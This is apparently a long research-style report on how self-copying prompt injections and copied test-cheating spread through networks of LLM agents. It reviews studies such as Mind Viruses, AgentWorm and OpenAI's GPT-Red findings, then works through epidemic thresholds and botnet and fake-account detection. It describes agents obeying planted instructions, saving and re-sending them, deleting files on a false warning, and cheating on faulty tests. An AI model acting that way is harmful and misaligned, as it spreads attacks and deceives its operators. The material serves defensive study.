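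The researchers then changed the links so that the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea. The extra hop may not be the only reason, because the search had developed the messages on fully connected teams. It had therefore favoured messages that convinced the first agent's direct contacts, whether or not those contacts went on to convince others. Messages developed for the two-hop layout might have done better.

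The links in a team may also change during an outbreak. Infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or excluding agents that had not joined them, and one proposed that the others ignore a silent teammate's messages. If agents acted on such a plan, the excluded agent would lose most of its links, and this would be visible in metadata.

A second experiment tested longer chains. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. Each newly infected agent then met clean ones, for up to ten hops. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at each hop and measured the probability of transmission as the share of clean agents that became infected.

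For instructions to carry out a specific action, such as saving an advertisement to a file, this probability fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers also recorded why transmission failed, and the result depended heavily on where the infected agent had stored the instruction:

| Where the infected agent stored it | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Infected agent didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
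|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, loaded at every start | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that kept the instruction in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session and never mentioned it to anyone. By the 1/p rule, an agent needs to meet two others to keep the spread going if the instruction is in its identity file, and six if it is elsewhere. The meetings were the same in both cases, so an operator could reduce spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their identity files, without changing the links between agents.

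Beliefs were less stable than actions. In some chains, the agents kept recruiting one another while the message changed. For example, a claim that agents depended on America's technological ecosystem became, several hops later, a remark about depending on Linux and standard processors. A filter that searches for the original claim would miss the later agents, even though each had learned from the previous agent to pass a message on.

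*Thought Virus* (2026) describes a different sort of fading, in which a bias weakened as it spread but did not disappear. The researchers gave one agent text that biased it towards a concept without mentioning that concept, and the bias spread through a network of six agents in both topologies they tested. A monitor that looks for instructions in the messages would find little in such a case, and the pattern of contact between agents would look normal.

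Newer or more capable models were not always safer. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the actions. Even the first agent, which had the instruction in its own identity file, refused to follow it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the team experiment, but in the chains it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So a model's response to one harmful message is weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

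The results also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with no defined identity picked up the instructions more often than those with the default one, and agents with coding tasks spread them less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed the messages came from a social network. The short warning mentioned earlier made agents almost immune, and warned agents sometimes convinced the infected agent that had sent them the instruction to remove it from its own file.

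Finally, the researchers tried to spread instructions through posts on a local copy of Moltbook, but the same search method failed to find any that spread well. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction, so even when one agent adopted it, that agent's reposts were too weak to convince others. The researchers had moderate success only when they combined the messages with a conventional computer virus, which could spread without relying on an agent's willingness to copy the text. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

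### What OpenAI's automated attacker found

The self-copying email described at the start came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that they learn to resist. OpenAI found these injections in June 2026 while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

The email was the simplest case. Cross reports that agents also copied injections into files and code comments. In one simulation, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A longer attack led an agent through a series of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, until it reposted the injection there. The email and file attacks worked on a research version of GPT-5.4-mini, while the Slack case involved the stronger GPT-5.5.

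Each example involves only one agent copying the injection, so nobody can use the examples to estimate how far it would spread. 杨 reports that OpenAI published the finding because this type of attack was new, not because of a real incident.

If the spread continued, its pattern would depend on the channel. An email reply goes to someone the user already corresponds with, so the injection would follow existing links one at a time. A file or Slack channel can expose everyone who opens it, so one infected agent could reach many others at once. The company now includes self-copying among the goals it gives GPT-Red in training, which should make future models less likely to obey such injections. But this training doesn't limit how many agents would be exposed if one of those models failed.

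### A cheat in networks of 256 agents

None of these studies placed language-model agents in a large network with fixed neighbours. Vaid did so in 12 networks of 256 agents, described earlier, all running on gpt-5.6-luna. He studied cheating rather than a malicious prompt. No message told the agents to pass the cheat on, and none was needed, because an agent that copied it automatically exposed its six neighbours to it in the next round.

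Besides the planted cheater, each network had 64 planted honest agents that submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test. The other 191 agents were free to choose. He arranged some networks as a grid, in which an agent's neighbours were usually also neighbours of one another, and reshuffled the links in others to make this rare. The honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test in some networks and stayed silent in the rest. None of the code was labelled as accepted by the system.

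On the first of two programming problems, without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The planted agent can't have been the only source, though. In the first round, 11% of the 191 agents cheated, or about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. At least 15 of the early cheats must have started independently, so an analyst who traced every case back to the planted agent would be wrong about most of the first round. Vaid's separate test, in which seeing honest teammates fail was enough to make some agents cheat, offers a likely explanation.

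Cheating reached 34% of agents in the networks with random links and 26% in the clustered ones. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, because clustered links often lead back to agents that have already seen the cheat. In the grid, a cheat can travel at most four steps in four rounds, so it can reach at most 60 other agents, about 45 of them free to choose. In a network with random links, four steps are enough to reach almost everyone.

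With a single source, that should have produced a much larger gap than Vaid observed. 26% of 191 is about 50 agents, more than the planted cheat could have reached in the grid even if every agent had copied it. Cheating probably started in many places at once, which would make the shape of the network matter less.

The experiment also had little power to detect a difference between the two arrangements. Judging by the number of agents in each analysis, only eight of the 12 networks worked on the first problem, and half of those had warnings, so the comparison seems to rest on two random and two clustered networks. The result is consistent with either random links speeding up the spread or no difference between the arrangements.

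Warnings had a clearer effect. Where the honest agents posted them, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Results were similar in small teams where one of six teammates had cheated: 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat if nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. However, the warning had to come before the shared record labelled the cheat as accepted. Once it had that label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

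Rejecting a cheat did not always keep later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated as well.

Vaid also tested whether the habit would carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the earlier conversation. The instructions in *Mind Viruses* persisted through the same kind of break because they told agents to save them.

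All the networks used one model, and none included Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat in the team experiments. A network's shape can affect how far a cheat spreads only if the agents are willing to copy it, so a cheat would presumably not spread in a network made up only of agents like Opus 5.5, however they were linked.

### One source, a thousand agents

An attacker who can address many agents directly doesn't need any of them to pass the message on. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how security researchers posted on Moltbook from several accounts and invited agents to visit a harmless link. In less than a week, the linked page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

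The platform's feed made this possible. Moltbook's default instructions tell agents to check in every 30 minutes and read recent posts, including posts by accounts they have never dealt with. The researchers estimated that spam pushed new posts out of view after five to ten minutes. An agent that checks every half hour would have had between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of seeing any particular post. Posting repeatedly from several accounts raised those odds.

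The network's structure explains how one team could reach so many agents, but the experiment provides much less evidence of how susceptible they were. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them, so the results don't give an attack success rate. In private tests beforehand, Zenity Labs found that agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored posts that looked like simple prompt injections. The count of agents is also approximate, since several agents can share an internet address and one agent can use more than one. Fewer agents might have run unknown code than followed a harmless link, which is a much smaller step.

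The researchers noticed that some agents republished variations of their posts. If those copies kept the link, some of the visits may have come through them, but the totals don't separate these from visits through the original posts. The feed alone could account for all the visits, without a chain of infection. This is consistent with *Mind Viruses*, which did not find highly successful spread on the same platform. An agent only has to read and obey a broadcast, while an infectious prompt also has to survive being stored, repeated and read again.

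The victims of a broadcast, like agents that visit the same malicious web page, may have had no contact with one another, so connections between them would not show how the instructions reached them. Moltbook's public data include comments but not reads. One of Zenity's posts received 19 comments from agents outside the team's control, so a comment graph would contain at most 19 edges from those agents to the post's author. It would leave out every agent that followed the link without replying.

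## Predicting spread from the shape of the network

Epidemic models use the links between agents and the rates of infection and recovery to calculate a threshold. An outbreak should die out below this threshold and can sustain itself above it. The models are well understood for diseases, but most of the rates they need are still assumptions for AI agents.

### The SIS model and its threshold

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, every agent is either susceptible or infected. An infected agent infects each susceptible agent linked to it at rate β, and it recovers at rate δ without gaining immunity. The model suits AI agents fairly well, since clearing an agent's memory removes an infectious prompt but doesn't stop the agent from following the same prompt again.

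Let p(i) be the probability that agent i is infected. *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013) uses this standard approximation:

dp(i)/dt = β (1 − p(i)) Σⱼ A(j, i) p(j) − δ p(i)

The first term adds new infections and the second subtracts recoveries. This is a mean-field approximation, which treats the states of linked agents as independent.

Early in an outbreak every p(i) is small, so 1 − p(i) is close to 1. The infection soon settles into the same proportions as the eigenvector centrality scores, and the sum over an agent's neighbours then equals λ p(i), where λ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix. The equation becomes:

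dp(i)/dt = (βλ − δ) p(i)

The infection therefore grows if β/δ is greater than 1/λ. The ratio β/δ is the average number of times an infected agent would pass the prompt along one link before recovering.

For the seven-agent example, set A's score to 1. The scores of A's neighbours, B and C, must add up to λ, so C scores λ − 1. The scores of C's neighbours must add up to λ(λ − 1), so D scores λ² − λ − 2. Finally, C and E together must score λ times as much as D, which gives λ³ − λ² − 4λ + 2 = 0. The largest solution is about 2.34, so the threshold is 1/2.34, or 0.43. The same calculation for the other seven-agent topologies, with every link working in both directions, gives:

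| Topology | Spectral radius | Threshold for β/δ |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| Tree | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Seven-agent example | 2.34 | 0.43 |
| Star | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Complete | 6.00 | 0.17 |

According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), the true threshold is never below 1/λ but can be higher. The estimate is very accurate for complete networks and less so for stars. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) traces the error to the assumption of independence. If D has just caught the prompt from C, then C is probably still infected, so D can't infect it again. The mean-field equation ignores this and overestimates the spread. For a large random network in which every agent has three links, it puts the threshold at 1/3. An approximation that keeps track of linked pairs gives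 1/2, which still differs noticeably from simulations.

### Why hubs lower the threshold

The chain and the star both have six links, but the star has the lower threshold. When the centre of a star recovers, any infected neighbour can reinfect it, and it can then infect all the others again. A star with *n* outer agents has a spectral radius of √*n*. With 100 outer agents, the threshold is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a ring, even though agents in the star average about two links and every agent in the ring has exactly two.

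A quicker estimate, described in *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017), divides the average degree by the average squared degree. Squaring gives hubs extra weight. In the seven-agent example, the estimate is 16/38, or 0.42, close to the 0.43 above. But for the star with 100 outer agents, it is 0.02 instead of 0.1, because the method treats the links as if they were constantly reshuffled.

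In one of the Moltbook graphs described earlier, the best-connected agent had 16,879 links. If all of them ran both ways, this agent alone would raise the spectral radius to at least 130 and push the threshold below 0.01. But most links on Moltbook run one way, and an infection can't return along a one-way link to reinfect the hub. Ignoring direction would therefore make the platform look far more vulnerable than its links imply.

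### Which starting point spreads furthest

Where an outbreak starts affects its size but not the threshold. In the mean-field model, the early size is proportional to the eigenvector centrality of the first infected agent. In the seven-agent example, an outbreak that starts at C soon becomes about 1.34 times as large as one that starts at A. If links run one way, the analyst has to reverse the edges before calculating eigenvector centrality, as with PageRank, so that it measures sending.

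Degree can be a misleading guide to how far an agent will spread an infection. In *Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak and colleagues (2010) simulated outbreaks on real social networks and found many hubs at the edge of the network that spread infections poorly. Such a hub can infect all its contacts, but the outbreak stops there if they have no other links. The highest k-core a node belonged to predicted its spreading better than its degree did. When they randomised the links, the two measures became almost interchangeable, so the k-core's advantage depends on the structure of real networks.

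The core also matters after an infection has started to spread. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) notes that an infection persists in the core when recovery gives no immunity. On Moltbook, the 140 agents in the 49-core would be a natural place to look for a prompt that keeps coming back.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how the starting point affects spread among language-model agents. They planted a false notice about a data source in star-shaped groups of four agents, built with the frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI. When they gave the notice to the central manager, it reached every agent. When they gave it to a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these rates are average shares of agents, the notice must often have failed to affect even the worker that received it, because one infected agent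 in four is already 25%. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much the manager's position contributed to the spread.

### Groups that mix different agents

The basic SIS model gives every agent the same β and δ, whereas a reproduction matrix allows them to differ between classes of agents. Each entry is the average number of new infections that one infected agent of the row's class causes in the column's class before it recovers. The spectral radius of this matrix is the reproduction number, and an outbreak tends to grow if this number is above 1. For identical agents, it is λ times β/δ.

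Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with two classes. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents use tools and read some of what the networked ones produce. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| Infected agent | New networked cases, before controls | New isolated cases, before controls | New networked cases, after controls | New isolated cases, after controls |
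|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Networked** | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| **Isolated** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Before controls, neither class can sustain an outbreak by itself, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But networked agents infect isolated ones, which infect networked ones in turn, and this loop raises the spectral radius to 1.092. At that rate the number of new cases doubles about every eight generations.

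The controls, which isolate messages, quarantine imported files, make saved state uneditable and remove infected agents faster, lower the spectral radius to 0.381. With them in place, one infected networked agent leads to an average of 1.7 cases, including itself. Matsuoka shows that when both within-class entries are below 1, the radius exceeds 1 only if the product of the two cross-class entries is larger than the product of the amounts by which the within-class entries fall below 1. Without the controls, this condition is met, since 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is larger than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14.

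*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in measurements of how preferences spread between agents that evaluate one another's work. Every entry in its matrix for several different models was below 1, but the spectral radius was 1.296. The number itself doesn't apply to malicious prompts, because it was measured for preferences.

Averaging over models can hide a vulnerable cluster. Suppose that, in the seven-agent example, A, B and C run on a weak model and catch a prompt 0.6 times per link, while the other four agents catch it 0.05 times per link. The average is about 0.29, and multiplying it by 2.34 gives a reproduction number of 0.67, which suggests the outbreak will die out. But A, B and C each have two links within their triangle, so the triangle alone has a reproduction number of 1.2.

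*Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives each node its own recovery rate δ and replaces the threshold with a condition on the largest eigenvalue of βA minus the recovery rates. This matters for agents because a prompt saved in a startup file lasts much longer than one that stays in a conversation. As δ approaches zero, almost any β is enough for the prompt to persist in a network with loops.

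### A fixed number of messages

The models so far give every link the same β, so an agent with forty contacts sends forty times as much as an agent with one. This is reasonable when an agent attaches a prompt to everything it posts, but not when it has time to write only a few messages. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) compare the two cases in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*.

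For a given false claim, the model puts each agent in one of four states: it hasn't received the claim, has received it but not repeated it, is repeating it, or has rejected it and still remembers the correction. An agent may store the claim for days before repeating it. This delay slows an outbreak but doesn't change the threshold for one, which depends on whether the agent eventually repeats the claim.

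If an infected agent causes τ exposures along each link, the reproduction number is q τ λ, where q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If each infected agent instead divides a fixed total of b exposures equally among its contacts, the reproduction number is q b, regardless of the network's shape, as long as every agent has at least one contact. This is because dividing each agent's links by its out-degree produces a matrix whose spectral radius is always 1. PageRank divides scores in the same way.

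Suppose one exposure in three succeeds. If infected agents each send 1.2 messages along every link, the reproduction number is 0.94 in the seven-agent example and 2.4 if all seven agents have links to one another. If they each send 2.7 messages in total, it is 0.9 in both networks. The same reasoning applies if every agent reads a fixed number of messages, however many contacts it has. An operator can get some idea of which case applies by checking in the metadata whether agents with more contacts send proportionally more messages.

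Cutting links can keep a network below the threshold, but it also leaves agents with fewer contacts to correct their mistakes. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their contacts. Each agent needs at least 16 contacts for its vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at 1/3, networks can meet that target and stay below the threshold if every agent has between 16 and 24 contacts, but no network can do both if q is 2/3. The calculation assumes that agents make independent errors, which is optimistic if they run on the same model.

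### Fitting the model to groups of five

Research on topology and safety in multi-agent systems predates these threshold calculations. Niu and colleagues cite NetSafe, a paper that Yu and colleagues first released in 2024. NetSafe found that the pattern and number of links between agents affected their vulnerability to several attacks. Xie and colleagues went further by fitting an epidemic model to agents' behaviour.

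They gave one of five agents a random codeword, ran the group for five rounds, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. They did this 20 times for each topology, then chose the β (the chance of transmission along a link per round) and δ (the chance of recovery per round) that best matched the average share of infected agents in each round. The spectral radii below are calculated from their network definitions.

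| Five-agent network | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Spectral radius | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links both ways | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Chain, links one way | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Complete | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted curves were close to the data, with typical errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points across the topologies tested. However, each fit had two adjustable parameters and only four data points, so a close match was likely. The model also gave every agent the same starting infection probability, so the fit doesn't test whether the model can predict how spread depends on which agent is infected first.

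The chain shows a serious limit of the threshold. A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0 and the model predicts no sustained growth for any β. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents, which doesn't contradict the model, because the codeword only had to travel down the chain once. An infectious prompt can also do its damage in one pass, so being below the threshold doesn't make a one-way workflow safe.

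β depends on the topology as well as the agents. It falls from 0.92 in the chain, where an agent hears from one other, to 0.37 in the complete network, where it hears from four. Agents may pay less attention to each message when they receive more, or repeated messages with the same codeword may add little to the first. In either case, an operator can't assume that a β measured in one topology will hold in another.

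Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of real attacks on six agent frameworks. The typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. Final attack success was 42% in CrewAI and almost 100% in LangGraph, although both are star-shaped. The researchers describe their growth test as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

### Projecting an outbreak among 40,000 agents

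*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading prompt on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with about 40,000 active copies. The prompt writes itself into an agent's configuration file and then spreads through shared channels. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, and the average for each model ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

They then used an SIS model to project what would happen across all 40,000 copies, assuming that each infected agent meets five peers per cycle and has a 5% chance of recovering. After converting these figures to continuous rates, the reproduction number is:

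R = ln(1 + 5 × attack success rate) / −ln(1 − 0.05)

This gives 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for Minimax-M2.5. In the projection, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected.

These numbers depend more on the assumptions than on the experiment, which supplied only the attack success rate. At a 5% recovery rate per cycle, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and meets 100 peers in that time. At 50%, the reproduction number falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the infected share to between 37% and 58%. The model also assumes that every agent has five contacts per cycle and that the network has no clusters or hubs. If an agent meets the same five peers in every cycle, most of its 100 meetings can't produce a new infection unless those peers have recovered.

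Contacts may be much rarer in office work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never message one another but read documents that their users share. In its main set of test workflows, an assistant received between 1.2 and 4.6 documents from other assistants on average, depending on the workload, so the average assistant could infect only a handful of others even if every exposure succeeded. In larger simulations, the attack still spread to 60–80% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops. An attack can therefore reach most of a group with a reproduction number far below 21.

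### What the account of collective loss of control measures

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent used an epidemic model to explain incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They propose that one agent occasionally starts doing something harmful by itself and others then copy it. Even a very rare first step becomes likely in a large enough group. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per decision, there is a 99% chance it happens at least once in 50,000 independent decisions.

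Wu and colleagues measured copying by giving models the history of an agent that was about to take a harmful action and telling them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model setups, the models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. When asked directly for the same action, they carried it out less often than when they inherited the history, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

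In their model, the reproduction number for identical agents is the copying rate times the average number of handoffs an infected agent makes before it recovers. If the measured rates applied to each handoff, an outbreak would need an average of more than 2.5 handoffs per infected agent at the lowest rate, or just over one at the highest. But the study didn't measure contact rates, recovery or whether the models would pass the behaviour on, so it can't provide a reproduction number. The models also received the harmful history as their own unfinished work, which may be more persuasive than a message from another agent.

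The researchers did find that with the default Docker setup of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, one supposedly separate run could read data from another. An operator who calculates λ from only the intended links would miss this path. Finding such a path doesn't show that agents use it, so it belongs in a graph of possible contacts, not a record of actual ones.

### Small groups and short tasks

A threshold describes average behaviour in a large population, and chance matters more in a small group. Suppose β/δ is 0.5 in the seven-agent example, which is above the threshold of 0.43, and only A is infected. A has two links, so it infects others at a rate of 2β. This equals δ, the rate at which A recovers, so A has an even chance of recovering before it infects anyone. *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks* (2016) gives a formula for the chance that an outbreak dies out, using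 only the spectral radius, the ratio β/δ and the number of agents infected at the start.

Niu and colleagues found no sharp change at the threshold in 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infected. With a fixed amount sent per link and q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a reproduction number of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20. With a fixed total and q at 2/3, the reproduction number stayed at 1.2 across networks, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28%. The network can therefore affect the chance of an outbreak even when it doesn't affect the threshold.

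Small groups can also run out of susceptible agents. In a test with six agents running on grok-4.3, Niu and colleagues gave one agent a false claim. That agent infected an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. Although 1.67 is well above 1, all the outbreaks they followed to the end stopped after one generation. They had told each agent how reliable its own information was, and only two of the six had information less reliable than the claim. The agents followed these ratings in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of adding links but is weak evidence of how easily agents accept false claims.

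Many agent groups finish their work before an outbreak can spread as far as it otherwise would. Xie and colleagues gave the LangGraph group a filter that checks claims in messages. The fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07, or to 0.04 with a stricter version of the filter. Because δ was zero with both versions, the group was still above the threshold, but only 18% of agents were infected by the end with the first version and 4% with the stricter one. For short tasks, simulating the actual number of rounds is more useful than calculating a threshold.

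### Repeated exposure and changing prompts

Most of these models treat each exposure as an independent chance of infection. If one exposure succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of three should succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). This holds if chance decides each outcome separately. But if 30% of agents always follow the prompt and the rest never do, three exposures still infect only 30% of them. The grok-4.3 agents behaved like this. The models can also underestimate spread, since an agent may ignore a claim from one colleague but trust it when it comes from three. A single success rate can't distinguish these cases, so an operator has to expose the same agents several times.

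The infection rate also depends on how the message is worded. When Xie and colleagues inserted an undisguised false claim, it rarely succeeded in most of the frameworks. When they presented it as company policy, it succeeded at least 85% of the time in five of the six frameworks, with the same agents and links. A group that is below the threshold for one message may be far above it for another, so an operator who tests only a crude attack will underestimate the risk.

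Agents can change a prompt's wording as they pass it on. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of spreading their attack over chains of up to five hops. When agents shared a malicious add-on, which stays the same at every hop, 96% of hops succeeded. When agents had to write out the instruction themselves, it became vaguer and less authoritative, and 74% succeeded. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoided this problem by having infected assistants send their documents to an outside server, which inserted a clean copy of the prompt. Using one infection rate for every hop is therefore more reasonable when an attack spreads through a fixed file or link than when agents rewrite it.

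If contacts or rates change over time, calculating the spectral radius separately for each period can also give the wrong answer. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) allows influence between agents to change every round, but its spectral radius test applies only when influence stays constant. Suppose agents in team P write to team Q in the morning, Q writes to P in the afternoon, and each infected sender infects two recipients. Neither half-day's network contains a loop, so both have a spectral radius of 0, yet the number of new infections doubles every half-day. Multiplying the matrices for the two half-days in order gives the correct result, a fourfold increase per day.

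## Finding botnets and fake accounts by their connections

Security researchers have developed methods that detect hijacked computers and fake accounts from their connections alone, sometimes with very few mistakes. Each method assumes that malicious nodes connect to the rest of the network in a particular way, and compromised agents may not fit that assumption.

### Random walks and peer-to-peer botnets

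A botnet's controller has to send commands to thousands of hijacked computers, or bots. In early botnets, every bot took its commands from a central server, so defenders could disable the botnet by shutting that server down. Many later botnets are peer-to-peer, meaning each bot keeps links to some of the others and passes commands along. *BotGrep* (Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues, 2010) looks for these links in records of which computers communicate with each other.

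Their method uses random walks. A random walk starts at one node, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and repeats. After enough steps, the chance of being at a given node depends only on that node's degree and not on where the walk began. A network is fast-mixing if this takes few steps. Peer-to-peer botnets are fast-mixing because their designers want commands to reach every bot quickly. BotGrep assumes that ordinary internet traffic mixes more slowly, and it finds bots as follows:

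1. Start a walk at a random computer, run it for a few steps, and calculate q(i), the chance that it is now at computer i.
2. Give each computer the score s(i) = (q(i) / degree(i))^(1/100). Bots get similar scores because their part of the network has almost finished mixing. Taking the 100th root reduces the effect of hubs.
3. Group computers with similar scores. Each group is a candidate botnet.
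4. Run new walks within each group and keep the computers among which the end points are spread evenly.
5. Repeat step 4 until the remaining group has no bottleneck, mixes quickly and consists of computers with similar degrees. The last condition rules out stars, which can also mix quickly.

In one test, Nagaraja and colleagues hid a botnet of 10,000 nodes in a day of traffic from Abilene, an American research network. The combined graph had 104,426 nodes, each a block of internet addresses. BotGrep returned 10,143 nodes, of which 9,905 were bots, a precision of 98%.

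In all the full-size tests, BotGrep found at least 97% of the bots, with a false positive rate of at most 0.42%. No single internet provider sees all the traffic between bots, so Nagaraja and colleagues also tested BotGrep with 40% of the botnet's links removed. It still found at least 91% of the bots, with a false positive rate below 0.6%.

All of these botnets were synthetic. Nagaraja and colleagues took real background traffic, chose nodes at random, and added links between them in patterns that a botnet might use. The tests show that BotGrep can find these patterns in real traffic, but they don't show that real bots follow them.

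BotGrep also can't distinguish a botnet from a file-sharing network, which may have the same structure. A defender needs other evidence, such as a few known bots caught in a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attacks. In *Botyacc*, Nagaraja later combined the graph method with an analysis of how the computers behave.

### A neural network that sees only links

BotGrep's designers had to choose its steps and cut-offs by hand. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Botnet Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, instead trained a graph neural network, which scores each node using information from its neighbours, to learn the patterns. Every node had the same starting value, so the model could distinguish bots from other computers only by their links. Its 12 layers let it use information from nodes up to 12 links away.

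Zhou and colleagues used graphs of internet traffic from 2018, each with about 140,000 nodes, and added four kinds of synthetic peer-to-peer botnet. They also added two real botnets captured in 2011, one peer-to-peer and one with a central server. The connections in those two were real, but the background traffic was unrelated to them.

| Botnet | Source of its links | Detection rate | False positive rate |
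|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-to-peer designs | Synthetic | 97.9–99.9% | up to 0.03% |
| Peer-to-peer | Captured in 2011 | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Central server | Captured in 2011 | 99.0% | 0.01% |

With 100 bots among about 144,000 nodes, even a false positive rate of 0.02% produces about 29 false alarms. If the detector also finds 98 of the bots, its precision is 77%.

Simple measures of position did much worse. Zhou and colleagues trained a basic classifier on each node's degree and the degrees of its neighbours. It found about 93% of the bots in one synthetic design but only 16–25% in the other three, and almost none in the real botnets. Bots usually don't stand out by their number of contacts, so a defender who checked only the hubs would miss most of them.

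The captured traffic from the real botnets included attacks as well as commands, which makes the results less impressive. When thousands of bots send traffic to the same victim, they form a star around it in the graph. Zhou and colleagues think this star pattern explains why the model found almost nothing with two layers but performed very well with three. The model may therefore have detected attacks in progress, and a botnet that was only exchanging commands could be harder to find.

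### How SybilRank spreads trust

Fake accounts present a different problem. An attacker can create thousands of them and link them to one another freely, but each link to a real person requires that person's agreement. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, use this difference in a method called SybilRank. (A Sybil is one of many fake identities controlled by the same attacker.)

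SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust among accounts that staff have checked and found to be honest. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its contacts:

T(v, next step) = Σ T(u, this step) / degree(u)

The sum runs over the contacts u of account v. The process stops after roughly log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its degree and ranks the accounts, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

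Suppose that E, F and G in the seven-agent example are fakes, and their only link to the honest agents is the one between D and E. A is known to be honest and starts with 24 units of trust. The base-2 logarithm of 7 is about 2.8, so three steps are enough:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
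| Step 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3, divided by degree | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

All four honest agents score higher than all three fakes. Stopping early is essential because after many steps every agent would score 1.5, making the ranking useless. Dividing by degree prevents fakes from raising their scores just by adding links to one another.

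The method works only if fakes have few links to honest accounts. If F persuades A and B to accept links, the same calculation puts F second, behind C. E also moves above D, although E gained no links. Cao and colleagues prove that, if fakes attach to honest accounts at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of fakes that outrank honest accounts grows at most in proportion to *g* log *n*, where *g* is the number of links between fakes and honest accounts.

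In a simulation with 5,000 fakes and a sample of 10,000 Facebook users, 1,500 such links, or fewer than one for every three fakes, were enough to lower the AUROC to about 0.7.

### SybilRank on a real social network

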